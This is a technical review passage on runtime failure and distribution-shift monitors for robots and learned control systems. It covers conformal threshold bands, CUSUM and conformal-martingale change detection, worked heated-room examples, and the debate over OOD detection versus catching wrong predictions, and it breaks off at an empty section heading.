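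STAC generated 256 plans at each time step, which took 1.45 seconds, while logpZO took 0.03 to 0.04 seconds. STAC's alarms also came late. On the nut task in its original setting, STAC's average detection time was 352 steps, although successful runs averaged 151 steps. When Xu and colleagues replaced STAC's constant threshold with their band, detection time fell to 119 steps. The band made detection faster on all four tasks in both settings, but it lowered weighted accuracy in three of the eight cases, including from 0.72 to 0.46 on the hammer task with the moved camera.

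### Bands in new conditions

In simulation, a band calibrated in the original setting still worked reasonably well after the camera moved. On the real robot, most scores did worse when the band was calibrated in the original setting but tested in a different one. The monitor sometimes flagged nearly every successful run. Xu and colleagues explain that successful runs in the new conditions were often slow or jerky, and suggest that some should perhaps count as failures. That may be fair for a jerky run, but operators will soon switch off a monitor that stops nearly every successful run.

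Agia and colleagues found a clearer case in a simulated task where two robots close a box. They set the thresholds from 50 successful runs in the original conditions, then changed the size and shape of the box. Before the change, three detectors that measured how unfamiliar the camera images looked flagged 2% to 5% of successful runs. After the change, they flagged every successful run, although the controller still succeeded 41% of the time. Another detector, STAC, measures whether the controller's plans are consistent, and they stayed consistent when the controller coped with the new box. The researchers' preferred version of STAC flagged 6% of successful runs before the change and 7% after, and detected 99% of failures over both conditions.

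A controller can also fail while acting consistently, for example by putting an object in the wrong place. In tests where most failures were of this kind, STAC detected only 44%. Adding a vision-language model that assessed progress from a video of the run raised this to 93%, but also raised the false alarm rate by seven percentage points.

When conditions change, operators can recalibrate with successful runs from the new setting. Xu and colleagues did this on the real robot and got better results. But someone must first notice the change and collect the runs, and the new band then treats the changed conditions as normal. *VLA-Scope* (2026) describes another approach, SAFE-CAST, which adds sets of contrasting images and instructions to a detector's training and calibration to prepare it for such changes.

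Small calibration sets are a further weakness of tests on real robots. Xu and colleagues used between 12 and 23 runs to set the width of each band. With 12 runs, the lowest false alarm rate they could guarantee was 1/13, or 7.7%, even if they used the largest deviation as the width. They had intended 5%. Agia and colleagues had ten calibration runs for a robot that pushed a chair, so the lowest rate they could guarantee was 1/11, or 9.1%. On this task, STAC detected eight of ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. One false alarm in ten runs is compatible with an actual false alarm rate anywhere from below 1% to over 40%.

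### Requiring two signals

A second kind of evidence could help remove false alarms caused by unfamiliar but harmless conditions. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) proposes FIPER, which raises an alarm only if two scores are high at once. One is an RND score for the camera images, computed on the features that the controller uses. The other is the entropy of the controller's planned actions, which is high when sampled plans are scattered instead of falling into a few clear alternatives. FIPER sums each score over a short window of recent steps, so a single odd image has little effect.

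An alarm that sounds only when both scores are high can't raise more false alarms than either score alone. If each score flags at most 5% of normal runs, this alarm also flags at most 5%, while an alarm that sounds when either score is high could flag up to 10%. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) uses the either-score rule, which catches more failures at the risk of more false alarms.

Römer and colleagues tested three simulated and two real tasks, some with altered objects or starting positions. They compared both rules using three kinds of threshold. The results below are averages over α values from 0.01 to 0.10, and detection time is given as a fraction of the longest possible run.

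| Alarm rule | Threshold | Failures detected | Successful runs flagged | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores high | Whole-run band | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| Both scores high | Constant | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Both scores high | Separate quantile at each step | 92% | 35% | 0.30 |
| Either score high | Whole-run band | 98% | 82% | 0.08 |
| Either score high | Constant | 93% | 57% | 0.20 |
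| Either score high | Separate quantile at each step | 100% | 95% | 0.02 |

The separate quantiles have no guarantee that covers a whole run, and they flag almost everything when either score alone can raise an alarm. FIPER still uses them for its main results because they detect failures earliest. Its reported detection rate of 92% therefore comes with false alarms in about a third of successful runs, while the bands with a guarantee detect 72% of failures.

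Even the band flagged 16% of successful runs, more than any of the intended rates. The altered conditions are one likely reason, since the guarantee doesn't cover them. Another is that Römer and colleagues trained the RND score on the same runs they used for calibration. A network usually fits its training runs better than new ones, so the calibration scores, and hence the threshold, are probably too low. The researchers acknowledge that the guarantee strictly requires separate runs, but report that using the same runs for both worked well in practice.

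FIPER's average balanced accuracy was 0.78, compared with 0.69 for logpZO and 0.68 for STAC. The advantage comes mainly from the two real tasks. On each of the three simulated tasks, at least one older method matched or slightly beat FIPER, though it was a different one each time. Römer and colleagues chose each method's window length and threshold type by its average performance on these same tasks, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic.

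They also tested logpZO with and without a window. When it used only the current step's score, it flagged most successful runs. Adding up recent scores reduced these false alarms with little extra delay. The threshold was again a separate quantile at each step, so many false alarms were to be expected, and the results don't show that logpZO would do as badly with a whole-run band.

### Tests on vision-language-action models

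A vision-language-action model controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction, and one model can carry out many tasks. This makes calibration harder, because a user may ask for a task that no calibration run contains.

Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, compared likelihood and distance scores with Hide-and-Seek, a classifier that learns from both successful and failed runs. They tested three models (OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5) on two simulated benchmarks and a real robot arm. They held the "unseen" tasks back from the detectors' training. Each cell in the table gives the balanced accuracy on seen tasks, then the accuracy on unseen tasks.

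| Test | logpZO | Mahalanobis distance | STAC | Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.658 / 0.545 | 0.670 / 0.513 | 0.665 / 0.624 | 0.852 / 0.834 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.786 / 0.681 | 0.788 / 0.634 | 0.619 / 0.490 | 0.885 / 0.892 |
| π0.5, VLABench | 0.618 / 0.674 | 0.637 / 0.611 | 0.615 / 0.591 | 0.856 / 0.713 |
| π0.5, real robot, cubes | 0.699 / 0.660 | 0.683 / 0.681 | not tested | 0.966 / 0.914 |
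| π0.5, real robot, kitchen | 0.895 / 0.837 | 0.779 / 0.630 | not tested | 0.968 / 0.972 |

logpZO's accuracy fell on unseen tasks in four of the five tests, and with OpenVLA it came close to chance. This is what one would expect of a score that measures unfamiliarity, since every run of a new task is unfamiliar whether or not it succeeds. On the real kitchen tasks, however, logpZO stayed above 0.83 and did better than one of the two older classifiers in the comparison on unseen tasks and better than both on seen ones.

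Park and colleagues gave the likelihood and distance methods examples of failures too, so that all the trained detectors would have the same information. The test therefore does not cleanly compare monitors that learn from failures with monitors that do not. The simulated results are averages over α = 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25, which allow false alarms in 15% to 25% of normal runs. The thresholds in FAIL-Detect are stricter.

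Park and colleagues also tried a likelihood score that requires no extra model: the negative logarithm of the probability OpenVLA assigns to each action it chooses. Its balanced accuracy was between 0.49 and 0.53, or about chance. The score measures the controller's confidence in its action, which can be high even when the action is wrong.

Whole-run accuracy can reward lucky alarms, because it counts an alarm at any moment of a failed run as a detection, even if nothing had gone wrong yet. For *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) therefore went through 1,500 simulated runs frame by frame and marked when each failed run first clearly went off course. Their detector learns from a selection of these labels, but its threshold is still a conformal band computed from successful runs on tasks it has seen.

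### Limiting missed failures as well

Any guarantee about missed failures requires calibration data from failed runs. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calibrates on both successful and failed runs. Its procedure looks for thresholds that, with high probability, keep the false alarm rate below one chosen level and the early detection rate above another. A detection is early if the alarm comes by the time a person would have had to step in. Sometimes no threshold meets both targets, and the procedure then certifies none.

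Testing a threshold can take only a few dozen failures. Suppose an operator wants 95% confidence that a given threshold detects at least 90% of failures. If the true rate were below 90%, the chance of detecting 29 failures out of 29 would be less than 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. So 29 failed runs are enough if the monitor detects every one, and more are needed if it misses any. Collecting that many is practical when the failure is a laboratory robot arm dropping a cup, but not when it is a burst pipe in a chiller plant.

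Podolinsky and colleagues set two targets. On tasks like those in the calibration set, both held in every experiment that produced a certified threshold, compared with 57% to 71% of experiments for other detectors. On unseen tasks, the false alarm target held in 40% to 86% of the certified experiments, compared with 0% to 21% for the others. This is a large improvement, but the target still failed in at least one in seven certified experiments, so certification offers little guarantee on unseen tasks.

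### Choosing the false alarm rate

The right threshold depends on how often the system fails, because this affects what fraction of alarms are real. Xu and colleagues' can-moving controller failed in 2% of runs in its original setting. Suppose a monitor detected 90% of those failures and flagged 5% of successes. In 1,000 runs it would raise 18 true alarms and 49 false ones, so 27% of alarms would be real. On the frame task with the moved camera, 47% of runs failed, so 94% of alarms from the same monitor would be real.

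The best threshold also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a stricter threshold for the can task would reduce false alarms from 5% to 1% of successful runs, but also reduce detections from 90% to 70% of failures. Over 1,000 runs, it would avoid about 39 false alarms and miss four more failures. If a false alarm wastes a minute and a missed failure wastes an hour, the stricter threshold wastes about 200 more minutes overall. If a false alarm also wastes an hour, because someone has to walk over and restart the robot, the stricter threshold saves about 35 hours. Estimating the false alarm rates requires only successful runs, but estimating the detection rates requires failures, whether real, staged or simulated.

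## How does a monitor tell a lasting shift from a few odd readings?

A threshold on single readings barely detects the half-strength heater on a mild day. A monitor can still detect the fault if it adds up small pieces of evidence over many steps.

### The cumulative sum test

The standard way to do this is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM. It compares two explanations of the readings: f₀, their density in normal operation, and f₁, their density after a particular fault. Each reading contributes the log-likelihood ratio

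ℓ = log f₁(reading) - log f₀(reading),

which is positive when the fault explains the reading better. The monitor keeps a running total W, which starts at zero, and replaces it after each reading with

max(0, W + ℓ).

The monitor raises an alarm when W reaches a chosen level h. If six readings contribute -0.4, 0.3, 0.5, -0.2, -0.9 and 0.6 nats, W takes the values 0, 0.3, 0.8, 0.6, 0 and 0.6.

The reset at zero matters because the contributions are negative on average in normal operation. Without it, the total would fall further the longer the system ran well, and after a fault it would first have to climb back to zero. Once the fault begins, the average contribution is the divergence D = KL(f₁ ‖ f₀), so the total rises by about D nats per step.

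If the readings are independent and both densities are correct, the mean time to a false alarm is at least e^h steps, and the mean detection delay is about h/D. Doubling the guaranteed time between false alarms therefore adds only 0.69/D steps to the delay. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), the statistician Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, to first order, no other test has a shorter worst-case delay as the limit on false alarms becomes strict.

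These are averages, and single runs vary widely. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows one simulated series whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 readings. The alarm came 60 readings after the change with h = 2, while h = 1 gave a false alarm at reading 112. The divergence here is only 0.005 nats per reading, so the formula gives a delay of 400 readings for h = 2, and this run's delay of 60 was lucky.

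### A heater at half strength

With a half-strength heater and u = -x, the room follows x' = 0.65x + noise, but the learned model still predicts 0.4x. Its prediction error is therefore

e = 0.25x + noise.

The variance of x rises to 0.01/(1 - 0.65²) = 0.0173, so the variance of the error is 0.25² × 0.0173 + 0.01 = 0.0111. That is only 11% above its normal value of 0.01.

A test that looks at the size of the error alone has to tell these two variances apart. Each step supplies

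D = ½(1.108 - 1 - ln 1.108) = 0.0027 nats.

With h = ln 1000 = 6.9, the delay is about 6.9/0.0027, or 2,500 steps. At one step every five minutes, as in the cooling plants, that is almost nine days.

The fault also ties the error to the command. The heater delivers half of what the model expects, so the average error is -0.25u, which equals 0.25x. A test that includes this dependence uses

ℓ = [e² - (e - 0.25x)²]/0.02 = 25xe - 3.125x².

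If the room is 0.2 degrees too warm, an error of 0.05 contributes 0.125 nats and an error of -0.05 contributes -0.375. The test of size alone gives both errors the same contribution. The average contribution after the fault is now 0.25² × 0.0173/0.02 = 0.054 nats, and the delay falls to about 130 steps, or 11 hours. On the cold day, each step contributes about 12.5 nats, so the alarm usually comes within a step or two.

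Using the same h for both tests exaggerates the difference, because e^h is only a lower bound on the mean time to a false alarm. If we approximate the total as a continuous random walk, that mean time is about 27,000 steps for the test that includes the command and 390,000 for the test of size alone. If we lower h for the test of size alone until both raise false alarms equally often, its delay is about 1,200 steps, compared with 110 for the test that includes the command, so modelling the command still makes detection roughly ten times faster.

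### When the size of the fault is unknown

Both calculations assume that the designer knows how much strength the heater will lose. Suppose the error is actually ax + noise. The average contribution to the second test is then (25a - 3.125) times the variance of x, which is zero at a = 0.125, when the heater has lost a quarter of its strength. With any smaller loss, the total drifts downwards as it does in normal operation, so the alarm may take a very long time to sound. The test also misses a heater that has become too strong.

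A designer can run several CUSUMs side by side, each for a different fault. With K of them, the guaranteed time to a false alarm falls to e^h/K, and adding ln K to h restores it. For four tests, this raises h by 1.4 nats and delays detection of the half-strength heater by about 26 steps. The delay is small, but the tests cover only the faults the designer thought to include.

### Betting against normal operation

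A conformal test martingale starts from any anomaly score and a calibration set, and doesn't need a density for the fault. The p-value of a new reading is the share of calibration scores at least as high as the new score, so a p-value of 0.01 means 1% of the calibration readings looked at least as unusual. The p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 in normal operation and cluster near zero after a shift that raises the scores.

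The monitor turns these p-values into evidence by placing imaginary bets that they will be low. It starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it after each reading by a factor such as

1/(2√p).

A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. If the p-values are independent and evenly spread, the average factor is exactly 1, so the bet is fair. The capital is then a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value, and the chance that it ever reaches C is at most 1/C. An alarm set at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely, however long the monitor runs. Three p-values of 0.01 at the start would trigger it, as would eleven of 0.1.

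A fixed calibration set weakens this guarantee slightly. If its scores happen to be low, all later p-values tend to be too small, and some betting schemes will slowly gain capital even though nothing has changed. Ranking each reading among all earlier readings avoids the problem.

Fair bets have a more serious drawback. The betting factor averages 1, but its logarithm averages -0.19, so after 200 normal steps the capital is typically around 10⁻¹⁷. When a fault occurs, the capital has to recover from this loss before the alarm sounds. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) describes this problem and applies CUSUM to the capital. In the version that *Testing randomness* (2019) defines, the alarm sounds once the capital reaches c times its value at some earlier moment. This version uses the logarithm of each betting factor in place of ℓ, and c in place of e^h. The guarantee is now that the mean time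 to a false alarm is at least c, but a false alarm may become certain in the long run.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, show that any monitor with a finite mean time to false alarm will eventually raise one with probability 1. They also prove that the original martingale's delay in detecting a change can grow in proportion to how long the system ran normally beforehand. Even the CUSUM version's delay can grow with the square root of the required time between false alarms, rather than with its logarithm.

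Their remedy is to start a new bet at every step and add up the capitals with fixed weights. If the weights sum to at most 1, the limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm still holds. With suitable weights and a learned score, the detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change. In a simulation where the mean shifted by 1.2 standard deviations, restarting shortened the median delay about 350-fold for the changes that came latest. The theory assumes independent observations.

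### An assurance monitor for emergency braking

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, combined an autoencoder, a martingale and CUSUM in one monitor. They tested it on a simulated car that had to brake for a stopped vehicle. A neural network estimated the distance to the vehicle from camera images, and a controller chose the braking force.

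For each image, a variational autoencoder generates N slightly different reconstructions. The squared error of each reconstruction becomes a p-value by comparison with 2,040 calibration images. The monitor combines the N p-values into a martingale value M, averaging over many betting schemes, and then updates a total by

max(0, S + log M - δ).

The constant δ pulls the total down in normal operation, and an alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold τ.

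The training images contained only light rain. In 92 of 200 test runs, the rain grew heavier than anything in training. In one of these runs, the distance estimate was off by almost 11 metres and the car crashed. The monitor detected the shift in all 92 runs, with average delays of 18 to 20 frames, or just under a second. It raised zero to two false alarms in the 108 normal runs, depending on the settings. Cai and Koutsoukos chose δ and τ by a search, apparently on these same 200 runs, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

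The martingale's guarantee doesn't explain these low false alarm rates. All N p-values come from one image, so an image that is hard to reconstruct makes them all small. With the betting factor above, ten p-values of 0.01 multiply the capital by almost ten million, although about one normal image in 100 would look this unusual. In one normal run, the autoencoder reconstructed a speed-limit sign badly, which raised the total until the car had passed the sign. The settings of δ and τ prevented an alarm.

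Computing time also limits N. With N = 20, the monitor took about 75 milliseconds per image, but a new image arrived every 50 milliseconds. A second version replaced the autoencoder with a network that maps normal images close to a central point and scores each image by its distance from that point. This version took about 2 milliseconds, and its average delays ranged from 12 to 21 frames.

### A plane taxiing into the evening

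A monitor has more time when the environment changes gradually. In *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022) simulated an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. A network trained on morning images estimated the plane's distance from the centreline. The plane consistently ran off the runway after about 6:20 pm, as evening fell.

The monitor pairs an image from each new taxiing run with a random older image, and a second network guesses which is newer. Without a shift, the network is right only half the time on average. The monitor bets on each guess, multiplying its capital by 1.46 if the guess is correct and by 0.54 if it is wrong, so on average the capital doesn't grow unless there is a shift. The alarm sounds when the capital reaches 100. The network keeps learning from new images, so it can adapt to changes absent from its original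 training.

Over 100 trials, the average alarm times were:

| Monitor | Average alarm | Relative to failure at 6:20 pm | Trials without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recency prediction | 5:12 pm | 68 minutes before | 0 |
| Conformal martingale, features from a pretrained network | 5:30 pm | 50 minutes before | 1 |
| Conformal martingale, raw images | 7:25 pm | 65 minutes after | 34 |

Both conformal martingales score an image by its distance to the nearest earlier image. Replacing raw pixels with learned features made the alarm almost two hours earlier on average, so most of the older method's delay came from its score rather than the martingale.

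Recency prediction needs at least 13 correct guesses in a row to reach 100, and it took 14.45 runs on average, so the network was almost always right. The task may have suited the network, because its original training used pairs of older and newer images from a sequence running from morning to late afternoon, and it could learn from these how images change as the day passes before the evening test began. The bet loses money on average if the network is right less than 62% of the time, so a subtle shift may never trigger the alarm. On small photographs with added JPEG compression, recency prediction needed about 316 images to detect the change, while the martingale with learned features needed 36.

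In 300 trials without a shift, recency prediction raised two false alarms, consistent with the 1% limit. Those trials used morning runs with random starting times. In a real deployment, successive runs happen in similar light, so the monitor might raise a false alarm on an ordinary afternoon because the recent images resemble one another more than they resemble the older collection.

Luo, Sinha and colleagues also tested a small robot that floats on a granite table and practises docking with a visual target. They covered a little more of the target after each attempt. Recency prediction raised an alarm at attempt 21, and the robot first failed at attempt 30. Neither conformal martingale had raised an alarm by then. This was a single sequence, but it shows that recency prediction can give a useful warning on real hardware.

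### Finding the cause with several monitors

*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* applied recency prediction to the same simulated aircraft, with one monitor on the camera images and another on the plane's position and heading errors. The researchers either added noise to the images, to imitate a failing camera, or moved the plane to an unfamiliar airport.

The correct repair made a large difference. Before either shift, the mean squared error of the position and heading estimates was 0.17.

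| Shift | No repair | Equal-weight retraining | Repair for the other fault | Correct repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy camera | 0.885 | 0.549 | 0.428 | 0.175 |
| New airport | 0.771 | 0.430 | 0.759 | 0.225 |

The correct repair for the noise was a new camera, and the correct repair for the new airport was retraining with extra weight on recent images. Replacing a working camera at the new airport made almost no difference.

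A bad sensor disturbed the outputs as well as the inputs, so the diagnosis depended on which alarm came first. When the monitors ran together, a noisy camera triggered the image monitor after an average of 15.5 runs and the output monitor after 26.2. At a new airport, the output monitor triggered first, after 16.4 runs, and the image monitor after 22.7. The order of the alarms identified both faults correctly in every trial, though the lead was only 6 to 11 runs. A third monitor, designed to detect changes in brightness, triggered first in 89% of brightness shifts.

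In a longer simulation, repairs triggered by the monitors prevented all crashes, while scheduled maintenance allowed about 3.5 to 5.6 per 1,000 runs. Scheduling maintenance at twice the rate of new faults gave a lower average prediction error than monitor-triggered repairs (0.248 compared with 0.281), but it still allowed 3.8 crashes per 1,000 runs because a fault soon after one service could cause a crash before the next.

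*WATCH* (2025) separates causes differently, by reweighting the calibration data as the inputs change. The martingale then tests mainly for a changed relation between inputs and outputs, or for inputs too extreme for reweighting to handle.

### Prediction errors in traffic

Prediction errors may stay high for a long time even in normal operation. Self-driving cars, for example, use trajectory predictors to forecast the paths of nearby road users. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, found that a predictor's errors switch between a low-error mode in routine traffic and a high-error mode in difficult scenes. They describe this switching with a hidden Markov model, in which the current mode can't be observed directly and the next mode depends only on the current one.

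The DC-MMD monitor collects 50 errors at a time, or about five seconds of driving. It pairs each error with the one before it, so that the pairs reflect both the size of the errors and how they follow one another. It then measures the distance between these pairs and pairs from normal driving using maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar the pairs are within each group with how similar they are across groups. It subtracts an offset from this distance and adds the result to a running total, called a CUSUM. The method doesn't need a model of the errors after a shift.

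The theorems have the same form as for ordinary CUSUM. If b is the alarm level, the delay grows in proportion to b, and the mean time to a false alarm is at least

50e^(qb),

where q is a positive constant. The delay bound requires the shift to stand out from the sampling noise within a block. By the paper's formula, blocks of 50 errors need a distance of at least about 0.25 after a shift before the bound becomes useful.

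The settings in the experiments also leave the false alarm guarantee in doubt. Guo and Su set the offset to the average distance in normal driving, which gives the total zero drift, not the negative drift they claim. The time to a false alarm then grows roughly with the square of b, not exponentially, so a somewhat larger offset would be safer.

On three sets of recorded driving, DC-MMD had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.93, compared with 0.77 to 0.88 for the next best method, and its detection delay was about 15% to 35% shorter. Guo and Su created the shifts artificially by moving recorded paths by half a metre on average, which more than doubled the prediction errors. They compared several delays at a mean time to false alarm of "2" without giving the unit. The unit can't be time steps, because the first decision comes after 50 steps. If it is blocks, the monitor would raise a false alarm about every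 ten seconds. With an unknown shift, DC-MMD was no faster than a CUSUM designed for a minimum shift in the errors, with delays of 16.7 and 16.4 respectively.

### Readings that depend on one another

If a monitor treats correlated successive readings as independent, it counts some evidence more than once. The hidden Markov model deals with one case of this problem.

In the heated room, correlation between successive temperatures makes false alarms much more frequent. Suppose a CUSUM tests whether the average temperature has shifted by half a standard deviation, again with h = ln 1000. If the temperatures were independent, false alarms would be around 10,000 steps apart. The actual correlation of 0.4 reduces this to a few hundred steps, below the theoretical guarantee of 1,000.

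The CUSUM for the half-strength heater avoids this problem because it scores transitions, whose noise is independent as long as the dynamics model is correct. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) covers dependent readings, giving lower bounds on detection delay and algorithms that approach those bounds when false alarms are rare. But a learned model with systematic errors will leave some correlation in the scores, so its operator should check the false alarm rate on long normal runs.

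For martingales, a common remedy is to use a short window. Cai and Koutsoukos observe that a martingale over a long series of correlated camera images keeps growing even in normal conditions, so the faster version of their monitor uses only the latest 5 to 20 images. *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) likewise treats the martingale as valid only over a short window, on the grounds that images a fraction of a second apart differ mainly by random noise and are therefore exchangeable with one another. But the guarantee also requires them to be exchangeable with the calibration images. If an unusual road sign is in view for half a second, for example, ten images in a row will have low p-values.

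Taking readings further apart is safer but slower. Luo, Sinha and colleagues use only one image from each taxiing run for this reason. Recency prediction needs at least 13 runs, so an aircraft that taxis four times a day would need more than three days to raise an alarm, while a fleet that pools its images could do so within hours.

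## Does a low likelihood mean that the controlled system will fail?

A low likelihood does not mean that the system will fail. It means that an observation is rare under a model of normal operation, whereas failure depends on how the system responds and what its operators want it to do. Some very unfamiliar conditions are harmless, and some faults make control much worse without producing any unusual readings.

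### Three changes to the heated room

Suppose the occupants raise the target by one degree and an engineer adjusts the controller correctly. If x still measures the difference from the old target, the new command is u = 0.2 - (x - 1). The extra 0.2 makes up for the heat that a warmer room loses, and substitution gives

x' - 1 = 0.4(x - 1) + noise.

The room follows the new target as closely as it followed the old one, so the control cost stays at 0.0119. But the density model is still centred on the old target, so the average state-density score rises by 1/(2 × 0.0119), or 42 nats, and the alarm sounds at every step while the new setting lasts.

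By contrast, a heater at half strength raises the control cost by 45%, from 0.0119 to 0.0173, but raises the average transition score by only 0.05 nats. A test that adds up evidence over time can still detect the fault in about 130 steps.

Suppose a wiring fault reverses the heater, so that a command for more heat delivers less. Ignoring noise, the room follows x' = 0.9x + 0.5x = 1.4x, and every deviation grows by 40% per step. The model still predicts 0.4x, so its error equals x, the current deviation. Starting from x = 0.11, about one standard deviation, the first four errors are 0.11, 0.15, 0.22 and 0.302. An alarm set at 0.3, or three standard deviations of the noise, sounds on the fourth step, and the room passes two degrees from its target on the ninth. If two degrees is the safety limit, the alarm sounds five steps before the failure, which is 25 minutes at five minutes per step.

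A state-density alarm set at three standard deviations would also sound on the fourth step, because the temperature itself is leaving its usual range. The faster the deviation grows, the shorter the warning. In a loop where the deviation tripled at each step, the same transition alarm would sound only one step before the failure.

| Change | Average state-density score | Average transition score | Control cost |
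|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 nats | 0.50 nats | 0.0119 |
| Target raised by one degree | 42.5 nats | 0.50 nats | 0.0119 |
| Heater at half strength | 0.73 nats | 0.55 nats | 0.0173 |
| Heater at double strength | 0.42 nats | 0.63 nats | 0.0101 |
| Heater reversed | grows without limit | grows without limit | grows without limit |

The double-strength heater raises the transition score more than twice as much as the half-strength heater does, but it reduces the control cost by 15%. If one unit of u changes the temperature by b degrees, the room follows x' = (0.9 - b)x + noise, and the model's prediction is off by (0.5 - b)x on average. The prediction error therefore depends on how far b is from 0.5, the value the model learned. The control cost is lowest at b = 0.9, and the loop becomes unstable only if b is below -0.1 or above 1.9. A score built from prediction errors contains no information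 about those limits.

With a fixed target, the state-density score happens to do better. Its average is the control cost divided by 0.0238, because the unfamiliar temperatures are also the ones that raise the control cost. This is no longer true when the target moves, and it would not be true in a plant with 50 sensors, most of which measure quantities that are not part of the control cost.

At the new target, the room is nine standard deviations away from the model's training data. The example assumes that the model is still accurate there, but a real learned model might not be. A score like the 42 nats here is therefore a good reason to check the model, but it doesn't predict that the system will fail.

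### Following an error through the whole system

Sinha and colleagues argue that, for robots in general, checking whether a model's input is unfamiliar is an important first step but is not enough to monitor the whole system. A wrong prediction may have different consequences in different systems, or in the same system at different moments. They therefore want monitors to track how uncertainty about a prediction affects the decisions that depend on it.

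In the delivery drone example, the effect of a missed detection depends on when it happens. At high speed, failing to detect an object in a single image can make a collision unavoidable. Suppose, for example, that the drone's camera takes ten images a second and a tree becomes visible at 20 metres. At 15 metres per second, the drone travels 1.5 metres between images and needs 15 metres to stop, so it can miss the tree in up to three consecutive images and still stop in time. At 5 metres per second, braking equally hard, it needs less than two metres to stop and can miss the tree in up to 36. An OOD score for the images would be the same at both speeds.

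Whether the system fails also depends on the pattern of errors. Sinha and colleagues ask how a monitor can distinguish occasional errors, which the system may tolerate, from the consistent errors that a lasting shift produces. If the drone's detector misses a tree in one image in ten at random, it will miss the tree in all of the first four images about once in 10,000 approaches. If it misses the tree because the species is unfamiliar, it may miss it in every image on the first approach.

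A controller also affects how unfamiliar its inputs become. Sinha and colleagues describe a drone that learns to predict how other aircraft behave from data collected on slow, cautious flights. If it then uses these predictions to fly aggressively, the other aircraft may respond in ways the data don't contain, and the predictions can become dangerously inaccurate. The drone can instead avoid aggressive manoeuvres where it has little data.

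A monitor that covers the whole system also has more evidence to use. For a household robot, Sinha and colleagues suggest comparing a learned controller's chosen grasp with a classical planner's, or using an extra sensor to judge whether the robot can handle the object. They note that it is often unclear what a detector's results on image datasets imply for a robot in use.

### Unfamiliar inputs or wrong predictions?

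Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers have been testing monitors against the wrong standard. A monitor exists to stop wrong predictions, so they want to judge it by how many it catches. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which the model is correct, and call the task of finding all other inputs out-of-model-scope detection. The scope is specific to one model and changes when the model is retrained, whereas OOD detection depends only on the data.

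One example uses a network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs and is right on 93.7% of the original test images. As the brightness increases in three stages, accuracy falls to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. It is always clear whether a prediction is wrong, even though there is no obvious stage at which the images become out-of-distribution.

Even a perfect OOD detector would fall short by their standard. Given equal numbers of original images and images at the second stage of brightness, a detector that rejected only the brightened images, and all of them, would catch 88% of the network's errors, but the network would have classified 55% of the rejected images correctly. The detector would miss the network's errors on the original images.

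Guérin and colleagues ran this kind of test with two networks and 27 sets of unfamiliar or altered images. Some sets contained new kinds of object, which the network could not identify correctly. In most of the tests on those sets, a perfect OOD detector would still miss more than 7% of all errors. It would miss a larger share when the images were blurred, brightened or maliciously altered, and it would also reject many correct predictions. Six real monitors ranked differently at catching errors than at finding OOD images. For example, the monitor that caught the largest share of errors did not stand out in the same way at finding OOD images.

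Monitors usually learn what is normal from all the training data, including examples that the model gets wrong. The same results suggest that leaving those examples out helps slightly. Doing so raised one monitor's average detection rate for errors from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of its alarms that were correct.

Nobody knows the correct answer when a model makes its prediction, so *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) calls the model's scope "purely theoretical". A monitor can check whether an input is unfamiliar without knowing the correct answer, and even before the model runs. *Monitizer* (2024), which presents a tool for building and comparing monitors, adds that a system must at least recognise an OOD input, because the network's answer is then unreliable however confident it is. That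 is fair, but unreliable answers can still be right four times out of five, as they were for the brightened photographs.

The two sides partly answer different questions. Guérin and colleagues propose a way to evaluate monitors, and the correct answers are available during evaluation. A designer can therefore build a monitor that scores unfamiliarity and then judge it by the errors it catches. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose alarm thresholds, uses the wrong-prediction standard in this way. The evaluation is still limited to the conditions someone thought to include, as is a benchmark of OOD images.

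In control, the correct answer is often available some time after the prediction. The heated room's next temperature can be measured five minutes later, so the transition score directly checks for wrong predictions. A car that misreads a traffic sign may never receive the correct label.

Hodge and colleagues give a separate reason to watch for unfamiliar conditions. An autonomous system's safety claims apply only within its operational design domain, so operators need to know when the system leaves it, even if every prediction is still right. Hodge and colleagues also describe errors that no check on the inputs would catch. For example, a model may fail to learn one traffic sign, even though the data contain it, if developers choose the training settings that give the best overall accuracy.

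A wrong prediction is a more direct sign of failure than an unfamiliar input, but a system can keep working despite wrong predictions. With the half-strength heater, the model's predictions are slightly wrong at almost every step, but the room usually stays within a quarter of a degree of its target. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) therefore uses an OOD detector to predict when prediction errors will exceed a bound that the designers built into the controller.

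### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

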